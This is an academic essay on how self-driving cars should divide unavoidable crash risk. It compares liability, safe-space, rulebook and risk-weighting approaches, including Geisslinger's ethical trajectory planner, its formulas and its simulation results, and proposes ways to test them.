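Kauppinen makes a philosophical case for the principle in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* In his main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver cannot brake in time. She can hit all three or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards Sven, even though three people will probably die instead of one.

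His reason is that the students created a situation in which somebody has to bear a risk, and it would be unfair to pass the cost of their fun to Sven. He does not claim that they deserve to die. They are "liable" to the harm, meaning that they have lost their right not to suffer it and that the driver does not wrong them by hitting them. For Kauppinen, people become liable in this way if:

- they were in a position to know that their action might create such a situation
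- they could have done something else without unreasonable cost
- they acted voluntarily.

In his next version of the case, three marathon runners take a wrong turn because of misleading signs, reasonably believe the road is closed to traffic, and jump over a barrier in front of a car. Like the students, they caused the danger, but they couldn't have known it. Kauppinen thinks they keep their rights, so the driver should minimise harm by steering towards the one person on the other side.

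He also sketches an argument from what people could reasonably accept. Anyone can object to a rule that might get them killed, but the objection is weaker if they could easily have avoided the danger. In a footnote he adds that people would have less reason to avoid creating risks if their moral code ignored responsibility. This incentive argument seems weak for pedestrians. Someone who runs across on red already risks being hit by any vehicle on the road, and a rule for rare, unavoidable crashes would hardly change their mind.

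The argument from reliance is stronger. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines seven adults waiting to cross. The first sees a car coming, judges correctly that she has time, and gets clear of its lane. Five others run after her too late, and the seventh stays on the pavement. If the car swerves to save the five, it has to hit one of the two people who judged the danger correctly. Lawlor objects that cars programmed to do this would let careless people put careful people at risk.

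To judge when it is safe to cross, people need to know roughly what cars will do. Reed and colleagues treat this predictability as a condition of safe operation. They cite a study by Goodall that found automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably partly because of where and when they stopped at junctions.

Responsibility, reliance and obedience to traffic rules often favour the same person, but they can favour different people. The table applies Kauppinen's account, Lawlor's rule against swerving into people and the compliance relation to four cases. It assumes that running into the road breaks a rule and that the car is heading for whoever is in the road.

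| Case | Compliance relation | Kauppinen | Lawlor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students race into the road; one person is on the footpath | Hit the three | Hit the three | Hit the three |
| Three misdirected marathon runners; one bystander | Hit the three | Hit the one | Hit the three |
| Three people flee a terrorist attack; one bystander | Hit the three | Hit the one | Hit the three |
| Two people push a third into the road | Hit the third, if being in the road counts as a breach | Hit the two who pushed | Hit the third |

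### What the car would have to know

The most obvious objection to the principle is that death is a grossly disproportionate penalty for crossing on red. Kauppinen can reply that it isn't a penalty, since the car will hit somebody whatever it does and can only choose whom. But he also thinks that liability comes in degrees. A person who crosses an apparently empty street at night has done much less wrong than someone who leaps in front of a truck. The law makes similar distinctions for drivers, and Reed and colleagues note that police often give only a warning for a minor breach. The compliance relation doesn't allow for degrees, because v(s) is either true or false.

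Lawlor asks whether anyone would hold six young children responsible for running into a road, and most people presumably would not. But excusing children brings the compliance principle into conflict with equal treatment. If a car protects a child crossing on red better than an adult crossing on red in an otherwise identical scene, it has treated them differently because of age, which is a protected attribute. The same conflict arises in the survey dilemma, where the rule-breaker is a little girl.

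A car also can't easily tell why somebody is in the road. Lawlor describes a gust of wind that blows two pedestrians off the pavement, and doubts that software could distinguish them from people who stepped out voluntarily or were pushed by an attacker. In another of his cases, a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, and the car can either hit the motorcycle or swerve into a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. The motorcyclist is responsible for the danger but her passenger isn't, and the car can't hit the motorcycle without endangering both.

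Kauppinen accepts much of this. He thinks that judging responsibility requires something like mind-reading, which people are fairly good at but cars of the near future will not be able to do. He sees this as a reason to restrict self-driving cars where they would mix with many drivers and pedestrians, though it must be weighed against the lives they would save. He seems to overestimate how well human drivers can judge responsibility. Ricky recognises the students as partygoers from their appearance and the time of year, but a real driver with one second to react may notice only that people are in the road. Software that can interpret images might spot a race number on a runner's shirt, but it would still have to work out that the organisers had sent the runner the wrong way.

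Lawlor's solution is to protect certain places instead of judging the people involved. He calls pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands "safe spaces", and extends the idea to anyone who is somewhere they are allowed to be. Under his proposal, a car may not drive into an occupied safe space to save other people, however those people came to be in danger. The car does not have to keep these spaces as safe as possible. For example, if another vehicle is heading for people on the pavement, a self-driving car need not crash into it to block it.

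A tester could check this constraint by running a scene with and without the people who ran into the road:

P(hit lane 2 | people in lane 1) ≤ P(hit lane 2 | lane 1 empty) + δ

When somebody else steps into lane 1, the danger to the person in lane 2 must not increase by more than δ, the largest increase the tester will tolerate. Unlike the compliance relation, this relation compares two runs, and the tester does not have to decide who was to blame.

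The two requirements conflict when the law-abiding person is straight ahead. If a pedestrian crossing on green is in the car's path and another crossing on red is in the next lane, the compliance relation requires the car to swerve, but Lawlor's rule against swerving into people requires it to stay on course.

Kauppinen and Lawlor disagree more sharply about passengers. Kauppinen argues that even careful users of self-driving cars are slightly liable, because they have knowingly chosen an activity that may endanger others. On this view, the car should by default direct more of an unavoidable risk towards its user than towards an innocent outsider. Lawlor replies, in effect, that passengers in a car that is driving legally are somewhere they are allowed to be, so the car is a safe space for them.

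In Tang and colleagues' opening example, the car should swerve under Kauppinen's view, endangering its two passengers to spare the two pedestrians. Under Lawlor's rule, it seems the car should continue straight, although he also counts pedestrian crossings as safe spaces.

### Three people on red, one on green

Suppose three people are crossing on red in lane 1 and one person is crossing on green in lane 2. The car must hit everyone in one lane or the other, and everyone it hits is a casualty. The casualty relation allows at most one casualty, so the car has to choose lane 2 every time. The compliance relation requires the car to choose lane 1 more often than lane 2. The table shows what happens over 100 runs.

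| Runs in which the car hits lane 1 | Runs in which it hits lane 2 | Runs that break the casualty relation | Compliance relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | Fail |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Fail |
| 51 | 49 | 51 | Pass |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | Pass |

The car has to hit lane 1 at least 51 times to satisfy the compliance relation, and each time it breaks the casualty relation. No car can pass both tests, so a tester who ran both would record "immoral" behaviour that no engineer could fix.

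Tang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing casualties only when the people in the two lanes are alike in other respects. If those respects include obedience to traffic rules, the casualty relation doesn't apply to this scene. But the compliance relation has no such condition, so it still applies and requires the car to hit the three people crossing on red. Taken literally, the relations rank obedience above the number of casualties because that condition is missing, even if 30 people were crossing on red.

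That is probably an oversight. Adding the same condition to the compliance relation would remove the contradiction, because a tester could then compare obedience only between groups of equal size. But neither relation would then apply to a group of three against a group of one, so the tests would accept any choice the car made. Real crashes seldom involve two groups that differ in only one respect, so the tests would not cover most of them.

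### Strict orders and weights

The simplest way to decide mixed cases is to rank the principles and use the lower one only to break ties. If a car must hit either one person crossing on green or three crossing on red, it hits the one if minimising casualties ranks first, and the three if sparing people who obey the signal ranks first. Kauppinen's view is close to the second ranking, since he puts shifting risk to the people responsible for it ahead of minimising harm. However, he calls this requirement presumptive, and elsewhere allows that averting a catastrophe may justify harming someone who isn't liable.

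A single scene can suggest which principle a car puts first. A tester can then check whether the order is strict by adding more people crossing on red. A car that always puts obedience first should never change lanes, whether three people are crossing or 30.

Another of Lawlor's cases shows that following a strict constraint can greatly increase the expected number of deaths. A truck appears in the path of a self-driving car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, there is a 90% chance of a collision, in which each passenger would have a 40% chance of dying, for a total of 1.8 expected deaths. If it swerves, there is a 10% chance that it hits a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10% chance of dying, or 0.01 expected deaths. Lawlor still thinks the car should not swerve, because a 1% risk of death is far from negligible.

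Lawlor compares the swerve to a surgeon who could save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent, with a 1% risk of killing him. Most people would forbid that. Lawlor accepts that the cases differ and leaves it to his opponents to show that the differences matter. One difference that seems to matter is that the surgeon would be using the man to save the others, whereas the car would not be using the pedestrian.

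Weights avoid such extremes by letting numbers and obedience trade off against each other:

cost = casualties + k × rule-followers hit

With k = 1, the penalty is 3 for hitting lane 1 and 2 for hitting lane 2, so the car hits the one person on green. With k = 3, the penalties are 3 and 4, so it hits the three on red. A tester can measure k by adding people on red until the car changes lanes. If k is 3, four people on red produce a tie and five make the car switch. Somebody still has to justify the choice of k, and k = 3 means that one person on green counts as much as four on red.

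Liu and colleagues tried to derive weights from data, using a measure called information entropy. The method gives a factor more weight when its values vary more across a set of dilemmas:

wⱼ = (1 − Eⱼ) / (k − ΣE)

Here Eⱼ is the entropy of factor j, ΣE is the sum of all the factors' entropies, and k is now the number of factors (five). The researchers coded each factor as 2 for the lane it favoured and 0 for the other, or as 1 for both lanes if it made no difference.

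The researchers' first set of weights uses only these codes for 84 dilemmas, so it reflects which dilemmas they wrote, not how people answered them. For the second set, they multiplied the codes by the shares of respondents who chose to go straight or swerve.

The two sets disagree about three against one when the three are straight ahead:

| Weights | Number of people | Traffic law | Score for swerving | Result |
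|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the codes alone | 0.196 | 0.170 | 2 × 0.196 − 2 × 0.170 = 0.052 | Swerve into the one |
| Adjusted for survey answers | 0.1015 | 0.2477 | 2 × 0.1015 − 2 × 0.2477 = −0.292 | Go straight into the three |

One of the 40 test dilemmas has these two scores, and most respondents chose to go straight. They also chose to go straight in another dilemma, whose scores fit a group crossing on red that was both larger and younger. This is some evidence that people put obedience above numbers, but in both dilemmas sparing the rule-followers again meant staying on course. The codes also record only which lane has more people, so 30 people on red would get the same score as three, and a tester could not find the number at which a car using either set would change its choice.

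### Rulebooks

Ranking and weighting both require a decision about every pair of principles. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, that can leave some of those decisions open.

In their system, a rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for example, can score how long the car was speeding. A rulebook is a set of such rules in which some rank above others, some may rank equally, and some pairs may have no ranking at all. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if:

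for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Suppose a car must hit either three rule-breaking pedestrians in lane 1 or one rule-following pedestrian in lane 2. The rulebook needs one rule that counts casualties and another that counts rule-followers hit. Hitting lane 1 scores 3 on the first rule and 0 on the second, while hitting lane 2 scores 1 on both, so each outcome is worse on one rule. Without a ranking of the two rules, neither outcome's better score can outweigh its worse one, so the rulebook treats the outcomes as incomparable and the car may choose either.

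The test can still fail a car. Suppose the car could also brake along the edge of lane 1 and hit only two of the people on red. This outcome scores 2 and 0, which is better than hitting all three by one rule and no worse by the other. A car that hits all three when it could have hit two therefore fails, however much weight numbers and obedience are each given. A car that skids across both lanes and hits all four people also fails, while one that hits only the person on green still passes.

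Censi and colleagues prove that adding a ranking to a rulebook never reverses a strict preference it already contains. Giving two rules equal rank and merging them into a weighted sum never does so either. An unranked rulebook can therefore serve as a common minimum, which one country can tighten by putting the rules in a strict order and another by weighting them. Any car that passes the tighter test also passes the common one.

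To find out which policy a car follows, a tester could compare its behaviour with three and then five people on red:

| Policy | Three on red, one on green | Five on red, one on green |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties first | Hit the one | Hit the one |
| Obedience first | Hit the three | Hit the five |
| Weighted sum with k = 3 | Hit the three | Hit the one |
| Unranked rulebook | Either | Either |

The planner in a real car has to choose an action, so developers add rankings until it can compare any two relevant outcomes. Two manufacturers could add different rankings and both pass. That is harmless when the choice is how to get around a parked car, one of Censi and colleagues' examples, but less comfortable when it is who gets hit. Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulation, not engineers, should settle the important priorities after public debate. They estimate that covering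 all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups, with human safety at the top and nearly everything else open to discussion.

One of their experiments tested the effect of giving fault priority over the severity of a crash. While the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, they gave its planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because this gave it more room to brake and lowered the speed of impact. When the rulebook put avoiding collisions that were the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed.

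This resembles the compliance principle, since the vehicle that broke the rules gets hit. But the rule is about who will be at fault for the crash, which also matters to the company that may have to pay for it. The crash was unavoidable only because the researchers limited braking to 3.5 metres per second squared. At the 9 metres per second squared that police estimated for the Tempe road, the car could have stopped in about 5 metres.

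### Searching for conflicts with formal verification

The conflict between numbers and obedience is easy to find by hand because it involves only two relations. With 200 rules, people will miss some conflicts. *Brake or Drive* (Rakow and Schwammberger, 2023) proposes searching for them with model checking, in which software explores every state that a mathematical model can reach and reports any that violate a stated property.

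The idea works on a small scale with the two relations. If each of the two lanes holds one to five people, either all obeying the rules or all breaking them, there are 100 possible scenes. Suppose the car must hit everyone in exactly one lane. A program that checks every scene will find 20 in which no choice satisfies both relations. In each of these, one lane contains only rule-breakers, the other contains only rule-followers, and the rule-breakers outnumber the rule-followers.

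A realistic model also needs moving vehicles, pavements, police officers and weather, which soon makes an exhaustive search impractical. Rakow and Schwammberger therefore plan to build it up in stages:

1. **Rules alone.** The software checks growing sets of traffic rules without their context. "You may drive at 50 km/h" and "You may drive at 100 km/h" conflict.
2. **Context.** The first limit applies in villages and the second outside them, so this conflict disappears.
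3. **The vehicle.** Some vehicles never meet a conflict. A light pizza-delivery robot need not choose between making way for an ambulance and respecting the weight limit of a bridge.
4. **Morality.** Moral rules may settle what remains. A car taking a badly injured person to hospital might mount an empty pavement if this could save a life without causing injury or damage.

Context would not remove the conflict between three people crossing on red and one on green, because both relations apply at the same crossing. The third stage is more promising, because the model may show that a car hardly ever reaches such a scene if it always approaches crossings slowly enough to stop for anyone its sensors could detect. The software could also list the remaining ways the scene could arise, such as people running out from behind a parked van, and engineers could work on those.

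In the fourth stage, somebody has to decide whether the number of people at risk matters more than whether they obeyed the rules. Rakow and Schwammberger expect many conflicts to fall into a moral grey area that software cannot resolve, and would then hand the decision to a person. They recognise that this would not help when a crash is one second away. Their paper sets out a research plan and does not yet report a search of this kind.

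A follow-up paper, *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025), moves more of the work to before the car is on the road. It defines a conflict as a situation in which, given what the car believes, no available strategy clearly satisfies its goals better than the others. Developers model the goals, beliefs and possible actions of the car and the people around it, and software searches the model for conflicts that could arise. The developers show these situations to the people affected, revise the model and search again. For instance, cyclists shown a car passing a cyclist at a legal distance might explain that spray from a wet road bothers them as much as how close the car is.

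The scenes this process produces can serve as test cases. The developers also specify in advance how to rank the values in each set of conditions, and when the car must hand over control. In effect, they write into the car's specification whether the number of people or obedience to the rules takes priority, and a tester can check whether the car follows it.

Rakow and colleagues also distinguish actual conflicts from those that exist only in the car's beliefs. Suppose the three people are crossing on green, but the car misreads the signal and swerves to hit the one person on red because it believes all four are breaking the rules. A car that put obedience first and read the signals correctly would have made the same choice for a different reason. If the pedestrian signals then switch, so that the three are on red and the one is on green, the car that misread them will hit the person it was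 supposed to protect. A tester who had recorded what the car believed about the signals could have found the fault in the first run.

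## Testing how a car distributes risk

A car that passes every cyclist closely to stay clear of oncoming trucks shifts risk from its passengers to the cyclists, but a dilemma test misses this because it records only whom the car hits. Testers can instead calculate the risk that each possible manoeuvre poses to each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, and then check how the car divides that risk.

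Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp developed a planner at the Technical University of Munich that makes this calculation in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies. They designed it to follow the European expert group's recommendations and describe it in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives the fullest account.

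### Estimating the risk of each path

Ten times a second, the planner works through four steps:

1. It generates a set of candidate paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each one puts on each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into levels of validity, for example by whether the car can physically follow them and whether their risk stays under a set maximum.
3. It calculates a cost for every path in the highest level that contains any.
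4. It selects the cheapest path, and the car follows it until the next round.

A neural network predicts where each road user will be at each moment, giving a most likely position surrounded by a bell-shaped spread of less likely ones. The estimated probability of a collision is the share of that spread that overlaps with the car's planned position.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is the estimated probability that a crash would seriously injure or kill the road user. It depends mainly on how much the crash would change that road user's speed. If A collides with B, the change for A is:

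Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by only 0.3. A second formula, which Geisslinger fitted to US crash records, turns the change in speed into harm:

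H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

The constants differ between people inside vehicles and unprotected people, so the same change in speed counts as more harmful to a cyclist than to a driver. The value of c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact.

On this scale, a crash certain to break someone's thigh scores as high as one certain to kill. In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp say they deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. The planner also doesn't know how many people are in another vehicle, so a full minibus counts as much as a car carrying only its driver.

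Finally, the planner multiplies probability by harm at each moment along a path. The highest value becomes the path's risk for that road user.

### A maximum acceptable risk

Before it compares costs, the planner applies a risk ceiling, R_max. If any paths are at or below the ceiling, the car must take one of them. If none are, the planner compares all the paths on risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time.

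In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car comes up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a ceiling on risk, the car overtakes, because the penalty for driving slowly outweighs the penalty for the risk. With a ceiling of 1 in 10 million, it stays behind the scooter, even though it has no rule about overtaking. The result depends on how far ahead the planner calculates. With one second instead of two, it can't properly assess the danger of overtaking.

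Choosing a maximum acceptable risk is harder than applying it. In *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), Geisslinger, Trauth and colleagues make a first attempt at setting this limit by comparing self-driving cars with other types of mobility and allowing for ethical and psychological effects on whether people accept the cars. A very low limit would be useless, since any car that drives creates some risk.

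### The formula for sharing risk

For the paths that remain, the planner adds a cost for risk to its costs for comfort and travel time. The cost for risk has four parts. Each possible collision contributes one risk for the car and one for the other road user, and n is the number of risks:

J_B = Σ Rᵢ / n

J_E = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2), summed over all pairs

J_M = (max Hᵢ)^γ

J_R = Σ rᵢ · Rᵢ

J_B is the average risk, so minimising it means choosing the path with the lowest total risk. J_E is the average difference between two risks, and it is lowest when everyone's risk is the same. J_M depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and the exponent γ brings it into a similar range to the other parts. In J_R, rᵢ is a road user's share of responsibility for the danger, from 0 to just under 1. The planner combines the four parts using weights w:

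J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − (w_B / n) · J_R

The first and last terms share the weight w_B, so together they come to (w_B / n) · Σ (1 − rᵢ) · Rᵢ. If a cyclist's share of responsibility is 0.4, the planner counts 60% of the cyclist's risk in this part of the formula. (The preprint prints the last term as w_B · J_B, which would cancel the first, so anyone rebuilding the planner should use the dissertation.)

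To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area that each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist counts as responsible for avoiding it. Motor vehicles always carry a small share because of the danger their mass creates. Responsibility can vary by degree, unlike in Tang and colleagues' relation for rule-breaking pedestrians. Geisslinger suggests that running a red light should count for more than failing to indicate, but leaves the values to later research. The method can assign responsibility to the wrong person, such as a driver who swerves to avoid something the car can't detect.

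Three of Tang and colleagues' four principles roughly correspond to total risk, equality and responsibility in the formula, which doesn't include animals.

Geisslinger combines several terms because each can give strange results by itself. He illustrates this with three choices. In each, one term alone selects option A, although he expects many people to favour option B. The last column of the table shows which option the first three terms select together when they have equal weights and nobody is responsible for the danger.

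| Option A | Option B | Term that selects A by itself | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Each has a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Total risk | B |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe | Equality | B |
| One is certain to suffer harm 0.6, the other 0.5 | Each has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Worst harm | A |

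Combining the terms avoids the strange result in the first two cases but not in the third.

### Levelling down

A milder version of the second case also remains. Suppose the car has a 5% chance of colliding with a van on either of two paths. On the first path, the crash would cause harm of 0.6 to each of the van driver and the car's passenger, so each has a risk of 0.03. On the second, the car would take the impact where it can't hurt the passenger, so the passenger's risk is 0 and the van driver's is still 0.03. The table gives total risk and equality a weight of 1 each and omits the worst possible harm because it is the same on both paths.

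| Path | Passenger's risk | Van driver's risk | Average risk | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.045 |

The planner selects the first path because it scores better, although it is worse for the passenger and no better for the van driver. Philosophers call this "levelling down", which means making people more equal by making somebody worse off and nobody better off.

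Whether the planner levels down depends on the weights. Raising the lowest risk in a scene by one unit adds w_B / n to the total-risk term of the cost function but subtracts 2 · w_E / n from the inequality term. If the worst possible harm stays the same, the planner therefore levels down whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. Equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues used in their first simulations, meet this condition.

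To find the weights used in the dissertation, Geisslinger ran an online survey in which people chose between pairs of options like those in the earlier table. Each respondent answered nine questions about two anonymous people, neither of whom was the respondent. Geisslinger then calculated which weights best fitted each person's answers. After he excluded anyone who had answered a question in under two seconds, 247 respondents remained, mostly young men and mostly from Germany. Their average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for worst harm and 0.12 for equality. With these weights, the first path scores about 0.016 and the second 0.012. The planner picks the path with the lower score, so it selects the second, which is the better one.

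However, the responsibility term can make the planner level down again, because it reduces the penalty for endangering a responsible person but leaves the reward for equality unchanged. With the survey weights, this happens if the person with the lowest risk has a responsibility share above about 0.55. The planner could then choose a path that is more dangerous for a pedestrian crossing on red, only to bring that pedestrian's risk closer to everyone else's. Geisslinger and colleagues chose the weight of the responsibility term so that the planner would never raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit. This safeguard works when the planner weighs only total risk and responsibility, but not when it also weighs equality.

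Someone who values equality for its own sake might accept levelling down, but it would be hard to justify to the passenger. The planner could prevent it in at least two ways. It could first discard every path that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody, then score the rest. Or it could replace the equality term with the sum of the squared risks, which is 0.0018 for the first path and 0.0009 for the second. Squaring still favours sharing a fixed amount of risk, since two risks of 0.02 give a lower sum than one of 0.04, but adding risk always raises the sum.

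### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, and people designed others to be dangerous. The ethical planner used the formula, the selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the standard planner did not factor in risk.

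The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. Because only the car could act to avoid a collision, the researchers left the responsibility term out of the evaluation. The evaluation therefore did not test how the planner would treat people who break traffic rules.

Among the 100 highest risks, the ethical planner with equal weights put lower risks on every group than the standard planner did. It put about as much risk on the car as the selfish planner did, but much less on others, especially vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and others not protected by a vehicle body). In the crashes themselves, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to other road users. The researchers attribute this partly to errors in the risk estimates and partly to the small number of crashes.

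Geisslinger later repeated the comparison with the survey weights and tested each of the three terms by itself. The table shows the total estimated harm from all the crashes. Harm is the probability of a serious or fatal injury, so a total of 1.5 corresponds to roughly one or two such injuries.

| Planner | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to vulnerable road users | Harm to other road users | Total |
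|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Geisslinger concludes that the ethical planner shifts harm from vulnerable road users to the car. Compared with the selfish planner, it reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91 and increased harm to the car's occupants by 0.51. But it also increased harm to the remaining road users, mainly people in other vehicles, by 1.07, so most of the added harm fell on people who had not chosen to ride in the self-driving car.

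The planner that minimised only total risk protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the ethical one and caused slightly less harm overall. Most of the benefit for cyclists and pedestrians therefore seems to come from counting their risk at all, with the terms for equality and worst harm adding little at these weights. Using equality alone protected vulnerable road users best, but compared with minimising total risk, it reduced harm to them by only 0.69 while increasing harm to the car's occupants by 5.42.

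Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The ethical and selfish planners differ by 0.33 in total harm, less than one serious injury in 2,000 scenarios. The scenarios are also much more dangerous than normal traffic, so the totals don't predict how many people such a car would hurt on real roads.

Adding a ceiling on risk (R_max) to the ethical planner made a larger difference, reducing total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 when the ceiling was 1 in 100,000. Lowering the ceiling to 1 in a million increased total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects this is because the simulated traffic doesn't react, so driving slowly or stopping can cause crashes.

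Readers can test other weights using the planner's public code repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. It includes settings for all three planners and instructions for running them on the 2,000 scenarios. A full run takes around 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor.

Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners usually follow nearly the same path, so a single drive would reveal little, and the difference becomes clear only over many scenarios. In a few scenarios, however, different terms favour paths that are more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. He suggests collecting scenarios in which the principles conflict to use as test cases.

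The planner's risk estimates account for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but they leave out the risk to anyone the car fails to detect.

### Are the principles compatible?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal as the planner. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they argue that Geisslinger and colleagues took some of the principles out of context, and that the principles may directly conflict in some scenarios.

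Geisslinger and colleagues trace the term for worst harm to John Rawls, who argued that the basic rules of a society should protect the worst off. The planner changes this principle by applying it to a single manoeuvre and leaving out how likely the harm is. Rawls also allowed inequalities that benefit the worst off, but the equality term penalises every difference in risk.

Conflicts between the principles are less damaging, because the planner's weights are there to settle them, but someone still has to justify the weights. Medical ethicists have had a similar dispute, and Kirchmair and Paulo cite books from both sides. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed reasoning from a few broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' choices. Bernard Gert and his co-authors objected that a list of principles without a theory behind it gives a doctor no way to decide what to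 do when two of them conflict.

In his dissertation, Geisslinger responds to this objection by saying that ethical theories tend to aim for complete and consistent solutions, while engineers try to improve on what already exists. He calls the planner a first suggestion. He also reports that for 80.6% of respondents, some set of weights could reproduce all nine of their survey answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. The formula therefore describes these people's choices well, but they may not all accept the average of their weights. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus, and thinks a future survey should ask people whether they could agree to a given setting.

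### Why risk depends on the viewpoint

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, raises a different objection. It argues that a planner can't distribute risk fairly if it calculates risk only from the car's own viewpoint, because the same manoeuvre may look safe from the car and dangerous from outside.

One reason is that a crash can harm the two sides differently. TUM (2023), the Munich university, explains in a press release about the planner that a truck can cause serious damage while suffering little itself, and that the reverse is usually true of a bicycle. Another reason is that the two sides have different information. For example, a self-driving car might overtake a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and then move in front of it. The self-driving car calculates a low risk because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout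 and can take its own plan into account. The other driver hasn't seen it coming and may feel in danger.

Tolksdorf and colleagues say that Geisslinger's planner accounts for neither difference. This seems too harsh, since the planner's harm formula gives the cyclist and the car separate values. But the planner doesn't account for how well other people can predict what the car will do.

Their own planner does. For each pair of road users, it estimates the risk from the car's side and from the other side, using a guess about how uncertain the other person is about the car's movements. They compared three versions:

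- The egoistic version minimises the risk from the car's viewpoint.
- The altruistic version minimises the risk from the other road users' viewpoints.
- The collective version minimises the average of the two.

They ran these versions in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions and the rest involved merging or driving on a US highway. They repeated the altruistic and collective runs with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car's movements.

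The collective version increased the car's own risk by 7.45% to 8.71% compared with the egoistic version, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.28%. The altruistic version, which gave up the car's safety entirely, had the worst overall result because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than they were under the collective version.

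Considering other viewpoints didn't always make the car more cautious. In one merging scenario, the collective version accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well. When they were less certain, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind the second vehicle.

These percentages measure the planner's own estimates of risk, not injuries. The researchers also set the uncertainty levels by hand, because models of what other road users expect a car to do are still at an early stage. Since the simulated traffic again didn't react, the results can't show whether drivers who could predict the car better would have avoided more crashes.

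Of the two reasons why viewpoints differ, only the difference in harm requires a separate measurement for each person. A collision between a car and a cyclist either happens or doesn't, so over many runs its frequency is the same for both, whatever each expected. A tester can measure that frequency directly if the simulated cyclist reacts as a surprised person would.

### Two tests of risk

Geisslinger points out that regulators can hardly force companies to use one particular algorithm. But they can test how any car distributes risk. Both tests below compare the path u that the car took with other paths u′ it could have taken.

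The first is a ceiling:

If some path u′ has Rᵢ(u′) ≤ R_max for every person i, then Rᵢ(u) ≤ R_max for every person i.

A car fails if it exposes anyone to more than the maximum risk when it could have kept everyone below it.

The second test limits how much risk a car may put on one person to protect another. Suppose the car had taken u′ instead. Let G be the sum of all the reductions in people's risks, and L the sum of all the increases. The car passes if, for every u′ that would delay it by no more than an agreed time:

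G ≤ k · L + δ

The number k sets how heavily increases in some people's risks count against reductions in other people's. With k = 2, the car fails if another path would have reduced some people's risks by more than twice as much as it increased other people's. The term δ allows for measurement error. The test limits delay because a car could nearly always reduce risk by driving very slowly.

In an invented example, a car passes a cyclist while a truck approaches in the opposite lane. Risks are given in millionths, with R_max set to 8 and δ to zero.

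| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Ceiling | Exchange, k = 2 | Exchange, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 9 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| In the middle | 2 | 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Close to the truck | 5 | 3 | Pass | Fail | Pass |

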